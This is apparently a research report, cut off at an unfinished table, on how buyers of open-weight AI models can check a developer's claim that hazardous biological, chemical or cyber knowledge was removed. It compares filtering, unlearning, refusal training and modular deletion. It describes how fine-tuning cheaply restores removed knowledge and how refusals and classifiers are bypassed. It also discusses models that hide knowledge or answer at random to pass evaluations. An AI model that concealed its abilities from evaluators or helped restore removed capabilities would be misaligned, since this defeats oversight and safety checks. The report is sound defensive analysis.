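# Verifying that hazardous knowledge is absent from AI models acquired from opaque developers

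## What the buyer is told and what the buyer can check

AI developers sometimes make a removal claim, a statement that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge is information or skill that could materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly biological, chemical or cyber. For example, a company might want a model for its laboratory staff but prefer not to send their questions to an outside service. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and installs it on its own servers. The developer that trained the model states in an accompanying document that it kept material on biological weapons out of the training data. The company wants to check this before giving a few thousand employees access. It has the model but not the text used to train it, and it could not afford to repeat the training.

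In this report, a "buyer" is any organisation that acquires and deploys a model, whether it pays for the model or, like this company, downloads it for free. How much a buyer can find out depends on exactly what the developer has claimed and how much the buyer can see of how the model was made.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Training data is the text (and often the images and computer code) that a model learns from. A large language model's training data contains trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and much of it comes from the internet.

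The weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output. There are billions of them or, in the largest models, trillions. A training program sets them by giving the model stretches of text, comparing its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights, but not as entries that anyone could look up, such as one on anthrax.

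Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model goes through the bulk of the data. Fine-tuning, which developers also call post-training, then adjusts the same weights on a much smaller set of chosen material, such as examples of good answers, coding tasks with a reward for success, and requests that the model should decline. The division matters for removal claims because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it, according to earlier research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

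### Three meanings of a removal claim

A developer who says "This model has no bioweapons knowledge" may mean that the model never acquired it. In that case, the developer would have used data filtering, which means finding hazardous documents in the training data and removing them before training.

It may also mean that the developer removed the knowledge after the model learned it. This is called unlearning, and it involves changing the weights so that the model no longer holds or uses the knowledge.

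The developer may instead have only suppressed the knowledge, for example by training the model to refuse requests for it. In that case, the knowledge is still in the weights.

An employee who asks the model about a dangerous pathogen may get no useful answer in any of these cases. The cases differ once someone modifies the weights, which can recover suppressed knowledge but not knowledge the model never acquired.

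Removal has a formal definition, and it is stricter than everyday use of the word. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, write *A* for the training procedure, *D* for the full training data and *D_f* for the part that the model should forget, which leaves *D_r* = *D* \ *D_f*. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, and *A*(*D*) stands for that whole distribution. Exact unlearning turns the original model into a new model *w′* such that

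*w′* ~ *A*(*D_r*),

that is, the new model is statistically indistinguishable from one that trained on the retained data alone. The sure way to get there is to train again from scratch, which for a large model costs too much. Most methods therefore settle for approximate unlearning, which asks that the new model come close to the retrained one, either in its parameters or in its behaviour on inputs related to *D_f*. The behavioural version brings removal uncomfortably near to suppression: a model that its developer has trained to answer as if it were ignorant could match a truly ignorant one on every input that anybody compares.

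The definition is about documents, but the buyer cares about knowledge. A developer can therefore describe its training data truthfully and still be wrong about what knowledge its model contains. Retraining without one virology paper does little if ten others teach the same thing. Even a thorough filter may not remove the knowledge, because language models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has let through.

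In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced the model Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training before the open release, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

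The model therefore solved about a tenth fewer tasks because of the cuts, but it still solved well over twice as many as its predecessor. Part of the reason may be that K3.1 Pro started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, and leaving documents out of the later training would not remove what K3 had already learned. Skill at exploiting software is also hard to separate from skill at writing it. None of this makes Moonshot's statement false, but a buyer who had read only that the developer removed hacking data would hardly have guessed 81%. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing that figure, since the laboratory company has only one sentence and no figure.

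### Who can see what

There are roughly three levels of access to a model, and each includes what the level above it in the table allows.

| Access | What a checker can do with it | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer interface | Send inputs and read outputs | Any customer, and anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Run the model without outside filters, read its internal activity, train it further | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware |
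| Full training records | Search the data, see what a filter took out, trace which data went into which weights | The developer, and as a rule nobody else |

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test can read or change its weights and internal activity. The buyer of an open-weight model can in principle run both, unlike a customer who rents a closed model.

In practice, the buyer often has less access than the table suggests. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill about three terabytes of memory, and a firm without that much will rent the model from a host. When Willison (2026) looked in July, seven providers already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A firm that rents from one of them can only send prompts and read the answers, even though the model's weights are public.

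Other parties may also have modified the file before it reached the buyer. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions. The developer made its claim about one particular set of weights, so the buyer needs some reason to think that it has the same set.

Whoever holds the training records also chooses what to show. Xue and colleagues warn that a provider could present only the verification results that make it look compliant. They are writing about services that delete personal data on request, where the provider holds the evidence that the person who made the request would need. The laboratory company is in the same position, except that it never had a copy of the documents in question.

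### The open-weight market in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released a month earlier on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The best American one was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each one's benchmark score, and on 3 December found Kimi 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months. A firm that accepts this delay gets a model it can keep. Amazon (2026) says customers wanted control, to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data, and Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners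 See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, adds that they wanted to hold down costs. In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models and 71% closed ones, with half using both. Open models rarely come with their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Releasing the data is possible, as a public consortium in Switzerland showed when it trained a national model and released the weights, data and training code together.

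### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One correct and detailed answer, confirmed by an expert, is enough to show that a model contains a piece of hazardous knowledge.

A bad answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge. It may also mean that the developer trained the model to refuse, that the question was in an awkward format or the wrong language, or that the tester gave up too early. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and a negative result shows only that the knowledge did not appear under the amount and kind of elicitation tried. The claim that the knowledge was removed covers all questions and all kinds of effort, including further training by people unknown to both the buyer and the developer. No list of failed attempts can prove that claim, although a long list by skilled testers is better evidence than a short one.

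The choice of questions further limits what a test can show. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers' private tests of their own models cover only a few routes to harm, so a model's poor performance on them guarantees little about the rest. The most informative questions are also ones that a responsible tester should not write down, because an exam that thoroughly covered the making of a biological weapon would, with its answer key, be a manual for making one. Most buyers do not employ anyone who could write such an exam, and any who do would be unwise to keep it on a server.

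### WMDP and the idea of a proxy benchmark

Testers get around this with a proxy benchmark, a set of questions that is safe to publish and on which they expect scores to correlate with hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues built the public example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). They were a consortium of academics and technical consultants, including staff of the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop and consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

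The writers began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to go through, and asked what a person would need to know at each step. They then looked for knowledge that comes before the dangerous point (a precursor), lies next to it (a neighbour) or forms one part of it (a component). In biology, the questions fall between textbook material, which a model should keep, and instructions for a weapon, which the writers did not want to print. The typical subject is expert-level virology.

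At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality. The consortium immediately dropped anything that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged each question in biology and chemistry, the fields of most concern. Outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against United States export-control rules.

Sources give two different sizes for WMDP. The first release, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions. According to the project's notes, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces them, the maintainers removed some cybersecurity questions in April because they were too long to run conveniently, and some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. The current version has 3,668 questions, the same number listed in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute.

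Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge by using 122 biology questions they had withheld during screening as too sensitive to publish. They gave these private questions to two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, before and after unlearning. Each model scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and the private score fell along with the public one. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, but it comes from only two models, both small by 2026 standards, and the test did not cover chemistry or cybersecurity.

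What a score means is a separate matter. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that an attacker would need, while a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. For a buyer the low score is the interesting one, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score is

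*k* + (1 − *k*)/4,

which is 25% when *k* is zero. Over 3,668 questions, luck alone moves the result by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction (one standard error). A model that scores exactly 25% could therefore, within the usual 95% margin, know the answers to nearly 2% of the questions, or about 70 of them.

A buyer could accept a margin of seventy questions if it were the only uncertainty. But the formula also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it has the relevant knowledge, and Li and colleagues note that a model may keep hazardous knowledge and withhold it. If a developer had trained its model to pick answers at random on these subjects, the model would also score 25%, and *k* could be anything up to 100%.

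To check a model for hazardous knowledge, a buyer can use the developer's documents, tests that question the model, tests of its weights, signed records of where the data and model came from, cryptographic commitments that tie the developer to one training run, and outside audits.

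## How filtering, unlearning and refusal training differ in what they leave behind

Even if a developer's claim to have removed hazardous knowledge is true, the buyer may get less protection than it expected. The amount of protection depends on whether the developer filtered the training data, used unlearning or trained the model to refuse. Some researchers have also begun to steer hazardous knowledge into one part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release.

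### Data filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public account of filtering. The researchers, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch that differed only in which text they had removed from the training data. They aimed to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP's biology questions.

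The filter has two stages. First, a language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents collected for WMDP as examples of what a model should forget, and a simple program searches every training document for those terms. The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which clears about 92% of the pretraining documents with almost no computation. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained on some 198,000 labelled documents to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology and other text. The classifier scores each document, and the filter removes those above a threshold. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

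The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. That was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short last stretch of pretraining on more carefully chosen text. A milder version used the classifier for the annealing data only and removed 4.96% of those documents. Both versions also removed a good deal of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the filter's precision at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was flagged wrongly.

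Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The model trained on unfiltered data answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filtered models fell to chance level on a version of the test that presents each answer without the other options. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, after the researchers had removed those a model can guess from the options alone, although a rival method applied after training lowered those scores further. O'Brien and colleagues found no real loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Their test of harmless biology excluded virology because it was too close to the knowledge they wanted to remove. The test therefore could not show how much filtering worsens answers to legitimate questions about viruses, which a laboratory company would often ask.

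In the same month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a filtering experiment that had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and chose a small language model fine-tuned for this. They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code.

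The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. That is the right way to count, but it also means that two thirds of the measured knowledge survived. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer from knowledge fell from about 12% to about 8%. A developer that had done exactly this could truthfully say it had filtered weapons material out of its pretraining data.

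The threshold explains some of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues chose one that preserved useful skills, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. The choice of classifier also matters, and its effect is hard to predict. The classifier that scored best when Chen and colleagues tested it on invented documents didn't help when they added it as a second check on real ones. Models trained on the doubly checked data even did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A developer that reports only its classifier's accuracy therefore omits the figure that matters, the reduction in what the finished model knows.

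Developers seldom disclose even that much. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly filter, "and who knows if they do it".

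### How well a filter holds up

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further and so put back what the filter kept out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (each step adjusts the weights once) on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the filtered subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

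Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking, the strongest of the safeguards added after training, stop working. This kind of fine-tuning is closer to what a buyer would do, since firms routinely adapt models to their own documents.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a lot, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the text to be the obstacle, since WMDP's relatively safe material was already expensive to make and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already has the text. It cites the 10,000 steps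 as the effort needed to undo the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present them as the effort the filter withstood.

In other experiments, filtering looks much stronger or much weaker, depending on how finely the developer filters and what the researchers measure. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents reduced the gap to a factor of about thirty. The finer filter was also harder to undo. A model with medical words removed needed thirteen times as much fine-tuning to recover as one treated with a leading unlearning method, while a model with medical documents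 removed needed only one and a half times as much. O'Brien and colleagues' factor of ten therefore does not apply to every comparison of filtering with other methods.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports the least favorable result for filtering: a filtered model of about one billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after training on some 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. Part of the gap between that and O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word of medical articles, which can improve quickly as the model learns how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with questions. When Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge throughout pretraining, the model needed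 about twenty times as much text to catch up, which is a large improvement on filtering alone but still only about two million tokens.

These published experiments used small models, which limits what a buyer can conclude from them. The largest language model in any of them has about 7 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. It is encouraging, though, that Rathi and Radford found that the knowledge gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.

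Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking interfered with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it without a model's help. This is a fair reply if the danger lies in finding the information, but it is less reassuring if the danger is that a model can explain it with an expert's skill and patience.

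### Protein models and the supply of data

A laboratory might download a protein language model, which trains on amino acid sequences rather than human language. Researchers use these models to predict, for instance, what a mutation will do. Developers usually release them with open weights and have favored filtering viruses out of the training data as a safeguard. Two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were both trained on data filtered this way.

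Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of filtering in models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The loss grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger. Increasing model size improved predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only about a third as much in filtered models as in unfiltered ones.

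Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so a much bigger model might be expensive to restore, though nobody has shown that yet. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, all with the same architecture. They also stress that their scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

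Scale, working with Princeton University, SecureBio and others, similarly concluded that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models like Evo 2 despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

The difficulty of relearning therefore depends heavily on who else has the data. Maiwald and colleagues left the work of finding protein sequences out of their estimate because most of the relevant ones are public. O'Brien and colleagues base their hopes for filtering on the assumption that good text on biological threats is scarce and hard to gather. A buyer who hears that a developer filtered its data should ask how easily someone could find the removed material elsewhere. If it is easy to download, the filter mainly protects against people who won't make the effort to get it and train the model on it.

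### Unlearning

A developer that already has a finished model can use unlearning instead. Most methods work with two sets of examples, the forget set *D_f* and the retain set *D_r*.

Training normally lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. The most direct method of unlearning, gradient ascent, raises it on the forget set. To protect everything else, the developer usually goes on lowering it on the retain set, and so looks for weights *w* that minimise

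*L*(*w*; *D_r*) − *λL*(*w*; *D_f*),

where *L* is the average loss and *λ* sets how hard to push. The second term has no natural stopping point, and too hard a push damages the whole model. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler variant, which treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer.

These methods work on the model's output. The WMDP Benchmark introduced representation misdirection, which works on the model's internal activity instead. The method pushes the activity in chosen layers towards a random direction when the model processes hazardous text, and aims to leave the activity unchanged when it processes anything else. Circuit breaking is similar but pushes the activity to be at right angles to its original direction. Influence-based methods estimate how much particular documents shaped the weights and try to remove that contribution. Editing methods change only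 the weights that seem to store a given fact.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes ideal unlearning as bringing the mutual information between the model's weights and the forget set, the text to be unlearned, close to zero. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, so a person who inspected every weight of an ideally unlearned model would learn almost nothing about that text.

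*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field up to mid-2026 and sorts the results into three levels. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, its internal traces of the material grow weaker. The third level, true forgetting, is the same as exact unlearning, and the survey found no family of methods that achieves it. According to the paper, gradient ascent takes the model down a new path instead of reversing the original training, so much of what that training built remains. Influence-based methods go deeper but rely on simplifications that do not strictly hold in large networks, and editing methods assume that knowledge is stored in one place, which is only roughly true.

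### How a model can hold what it never outputs

The difference between removing and hiding has a precise form, which Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, work out. At each step a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *R*. Its last layer turns *R* into a score for every token in the vocabulary,

*V* = *WR* + *b*,

and then turns the scores into probabilities,

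*P*(*i*) = exp(*V_i*) / Σ_j exp(*V_j*).

Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. If moving the hidden state in some direction *v* raises every score equally, the model could store the answer to a question as a position along *v*. Nobody could detect the answer from the output, because the output would be the same at every position.

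Few directions will be that perfect, so Reisizadeh and colleagues let *ε* stand for how unevenly a unit step along *v* moves the scores. They prove that the output reveals at most *ε*² Var(*μ*) about the answer, where *μ* is the average position along *v* for each answer, so the leak shrinks to zero as *ε* does. The hidden state still holds some minimum amount of information about the answer, and this minimum depends only on the earlier layers. Unlearning that changes how the last layer reads the hidden state can therefore keep the answer out of the model's output completely without erasing anything.

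The proof shows that hiding is possible, not that any particular developer's model does it. Reisizadeh and colleagues also looked inside models treated with several leading unlearning methods and found that much of the knowledge remained. One model was asked in which year a television presenter had hosted a certain stag party. It answered 2004, but the correct year, 2005, was still readable three layers earlier. Such tests need access to the weights. The researchers' own method, which trains the model against attempts to read its hidden layers, does better. Deliberate relearning on news articles still recovered some knowledge, but 19% less than with an earlier method designed for the same purpose.

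Critics' main evidence against unlearning is how quickly the knowledge returns. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model in several ways, then fine-tuned it on biology text until it matched a model that had learned the subject normally. This took 13 million tokens after representation misdirection and 85 to 92 million after filtering.

Quick relearning does not prove, however, that the knowledge was there all along. A model that knows plenty of chemistry and general biology may pick up a missing subject fast because it already knows related material. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after a novel's length of text, although it had trained without most medical documents. Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one is therefore more informative than measuring relearning speed alone. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unlearned model recovered about seven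 times faster than the filtered one. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because removal offers poor protection if a little training brings the knowledge back, whether it was hidden or relearned.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer collects requests the model should turn down, pairs them with polite refusals, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs until it refuses similar requests by itself. Many developers also add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

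Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that its refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but do not change the knowledge stored in the model. O'Brien makes the same point about refusal training in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* and adds that it does not work as a safeguard for open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing ability, which a little more fine-tuning can remove. Classifiers are even weaker once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

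A buyer can also infer little from a refusal about which method the developer used. Rathi and Radford took models trained on data without medical words and taught them to refuse medical questions. These models refused such questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and still answered ordinary requests. The unfamiliarity of the subject seems to be enough to trigger a refusal. Models whose training data was filtered by whole documents did poorly, refusing harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones.

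### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering depends on labels, and a filter will miss some documents in a collection of many millions. Training that confines knowledge to removable parameters is meant to reduce the harm from those misses.

Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their largest test, which used English Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, this part was one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in the block that follows. Training on text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights. The reserved part is off during training on text that is certainly about something else, and text with no clear label updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

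Once the reserved part has become good at biology, biology text that the labels missed tends to change that part most, so the knowledge ends up where the developer will delete it. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model from which they wanted to remove Spanish. The labels had missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, and the model learned about as much from them as an ordinary model would from one million. The Wikipedia model withstood fine-tuning about as well as a strictly filtered one, but training it took about 5% more computing. It had only 254 million parameters and was too weak for a test like WMDP to be informative. The researchers also expect it to use hazardous text from a prompt just as filtered models do.

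In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) introduced GRAM, a method that adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject, in their case virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can then delete any combination of the four modules, so one training run can produce sixteen different models. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed about as much ability as filtering would have, and the removal held up about as well against a small amount of hostile fine-tuning. They also tested a method of unlearning after training, which looked effective until fine-tuning restored most of the ability.

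GRAM had its clearest advantage when half the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability in a subject as the share of normal training an ordinary model would need to match it. On the subjects meant to be removed, filtered models reached 85% and GRAM 60%. Both figures include general command of the language, which accounts for much of the ability to predict any text.

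The separation between modules is incomplete. In Anthropic's simple description, the general weights stay frozen while the model trains on text about a sensitive subject. In the experiment with realistic data, Roland and colleagues let such text change the general weights half of the time, because the module works better that way. They also found that turning a module back up from zero fully restores the ability, so a buyer who hears that a developer has disabled the virology module would need to know whether the module is still in the file. For now the question is hypothetical for Claude at least, because Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

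### What each claim is worth if it is true

A buyer who believes the developer's claims still has to consider what will happen to the model after acquiring it. The buyer may fine-tune the model on its own documents, and its staff will paste text into the model.

| What the developer did | What the weights still hold | After the buyer's own harmless fine-tuning | When a user supplies hazardous text |
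|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered the pretraining data | What the filter missed, and what the model inferred from the rest | Hazardous knowledge did not return in the published test | The model uses it |
| Unlearned the material | Often much of the knowledge, in a form that ordinary output does not show | Knowledge can return quickly, as it did with circuit breaking | Circuit breaking hinders the model; for other methods it depends |
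| Trained the model to refuse | All of it | Refusals can weaken | The model declines, unless the user finds a way round |
| Confined the knowledge to a part and deleted it | Little, if the labels were good enough | No published test | The model probably uses it |

Filtering gives the buyer the most assurance, because it is the only method here whose effects researchers have seen survive ordinary adaptation. If the laboratory company fine-tunes a filtered model on ten years of internal reports, the model should gain no knowledge of weapons unless the reports cover the filtered subjects, as a vaccine company's might. In that case, fine-tuning would teach the model what its developer had left out, and with a protein model this could happen routinely.

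The company could also lose much of the benefit of filtering without changing the weights. Connecting the model to a search engine or a library of scientific papers is an obvious step for a laboratory, and it supplies the text that the filter removed. The company would then need to control what the model can look up and what it may answer, as it would for a model trained on unfiltered data.

An unlearning claim stays valid for less time. The developer's pre-release tests describe the model as it was then, and one round of harmless fine-tuning may make them out of date. A buyer who relies on unlearning should either leave the weights unchanged or repeat the tests after every change.

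Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence against hazardous knowledge. This is right for a model that strangers can download, but too strict for some buyers. If a company's employees can reach the model only through a chat window, and a few trusted administrators control the weights, refusals and screening programs stop the casual misuse the company is most likely to see, though they are less reliable against determined users. They work only while the company keeps them in place, which makes them more the company's safeguard than the developer's.

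None of these precautions affects anyone else who downloads the same file and fine-tunes it on whatever text they have.

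## What model cards, data summaries and licences commit a developer to

Developers usually describe how they dealt with hazardous knowledge in a model card, a document published alongside the weights. The one sentence about biological weapons available to the laboratory company most likely comes from such a card. On Hugging Face, a model card is an ordinary text file that the uploader can write and later change without anyone's approval.

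The buyer may also find a summary of the training data, which European and Californian law now require in some form, and will nearly always find a licence. A developer that misstates something in these documents risks a fine in some cases and faces no penalty in others.

### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They imagined a page or two in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They were mainly concerned about models that work well on average but badly for some groups of people. One of their two example cards breaks down a smile detector's errors by the age and gender of the person photographed.

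The original model card format was illustrated with a smile detector, which holds no hazardous knowledge, and it has no section for reporting such knowledge. The format also calls for little information about training data. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" accepts that a developer might have to keep its data confidential, and then asks only for some basic statistics.

Datasheets are better suited than model cards to removal claims. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018 and proposed a long list of questions for the people who made a dataset. Three bear directly on filtering: whether the makers cleaned the data, for instance by removing items; whether they kept the raw data; and whether the cleaning software is available. With full answers, a buyer would know what the filter targeted, and somebody else could repeat the work. But a datasheet describes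 a dataset, and developers of open-weight models rarely release their datasets, so the buyer usually gets a model card and no datasheet.

Nobody routinely checks model cards or data summaries. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on its writers' honesty. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as outside audits.

### What developers disclose about filtering

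A buyer would want to know whether the developer filtered its data, for which topics, by what method and with what result, and whether anyone else checked. Developers vary widely in how much of this they disclose.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the data filtering for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its model card, *gpt oss*, says the company reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, that were meant to catch chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, adds that several biology datasets were cut to about half their size, which makes the subject rarer in the training data but does not remove it.

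OpenAI has not published how much text its filters removed or how often they were wrong, so a buyer can't tell whether the filters resembled the strict one that O'Brien and colleagues built or the milder one in Anthropic's experiment, which left two thirds of the measured knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues write that some model providers report filtering for safety but none describe how they do it.

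OpenAI's online summary, *gpt oss model card*, reports that the finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below the level the company calls "High" in biology and chemistry, in cyber and in AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, High means roughly that a model could give a novice real help towards making a known threat. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI then fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber tasks, using its own advanced training methods. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still did not reach High. Outside experts had commented on the testing method.

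Few developers test their open models this hard before releasing them. But OpenAI reported no comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so a reader can't tell whether the filter kept gpt-oss below the High threshold or whether a model of that size would have stayed below it anyway. A model could also know a good deal of expert virology and still fall below that threshold.

Moonshot published the comparison that is missing for gpt-oss. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw its model get steadily better at exploiting software as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

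Moonshot measured the effect of the removal on realistic tasks. The model received the source code and compiled version of software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the software run code the model chose.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of open models, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already solved 85.7% of the same tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro. The release may well meet Moonshot's aim, but a buyer who wanted a model with little hacking skill would need a different one. Maier calls the with-and-without comparison rare and worth having, but says outsiders can't check it because the benchmark is internal.

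In its model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from March 2025, Google says that it filtered out child sexual abuse material and certain personal data, and also filtered for quality and safety in line with its policies. It is unclear from the card whether any of these filters dealt with weapons. In the accompanying technical report, Google describes multiple-choice tests on CBRN subjects and judges the model's knowledge to be low, but gives no score.

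The table sets these three releases beside the research models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance*.

| Release | Filtering of hazardous knowledge claimed? | Topics | Method | Test results | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
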